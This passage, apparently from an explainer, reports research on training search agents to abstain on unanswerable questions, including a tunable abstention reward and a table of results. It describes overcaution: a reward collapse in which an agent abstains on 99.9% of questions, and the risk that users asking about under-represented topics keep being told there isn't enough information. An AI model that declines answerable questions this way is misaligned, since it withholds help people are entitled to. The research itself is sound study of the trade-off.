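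When Xie and colleagues let o4-mini search more, its accuracy levelled off at around seven searches, while it kept getting worse at abstaining on unanswerable questions. Search can also make a model overconfident. In Kale's test, the average gap between GPT-5-mini's stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 10 to 27 percentage points when search was available.

Instructions can help models abstain when they should. When Xie and colleagues added examples of good abstentions to the prompt, correct abstention rose from 50.2% to 63.4% across six models, and accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than 2 points. Coelho and colleagues' prompt offered "unclear" as a verdict, which may be why their agents became more cautious with search.

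### Training a search agent to abstain

In July 2026, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, changed the reward itself. A right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one earns 0, while the starting reward for abstaining depends on the question:

reward for abstaining = 1 − *p*^γ

Here *p* is how often the agent got that question right before this stage of training, with a minimum of 5%. The "courage" factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.2, abstaining earns 0.13 on a question the agent gets right half the time and 0.45 on one it gets right 5% of the time. At this setting, answering has the higher expected reward when *p* is above about 25%. At γ = 1, that threshold is 50%. During training, the system lowers the reward if the agent abstains more than expected and raises it if the agent abstains less.

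The researchers first taught Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia by imitating a stronger model, then applied different rewards. The baseline gave no points for abstaining. These are average results on three sets of questions that require combining several facts:

| Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Adjusted, γ = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
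| Adjusted, γ = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.6 | 43.8% | 14.1% | 42.1% |

At γ = 0.2, the agent gave about 16 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the baseline and only 2 fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 55.9% to 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues prefer this setting because it has the highest F1 score, 58.5% compared with 55.6% for the baseline. *SimpleQA Verified* uses the same type of score, which penalizes guessing only lightly. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, γ = 1 does better, with a net score of 29.9 compared with 25.0 for γ = 0.2, and a fixed reward of 0.6 does almost as well, with 29.7.

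The adjusted reward had a clearer advantage when the agent skipped the imitation stage. Without that stage, a fixed reward of 0.05 made the agent abstain on 99.9% of questions, much like the collapse Che and colleagues described. With the adjusted reward at γ = 0.2, it abstained on 24.6% and got 45.9% right.

The experiment used one small model and questions that Wikipedia can mostly answer, so it doesn't show how well the method works when no page exists. The method also rewards abstention most on the questions the agent usually gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues warn that people who ask about under-represented topics may therefore keep hearing that there isn't enough information. A lower γ would reduce those refusals, but the agent would guess more often on the same topics.
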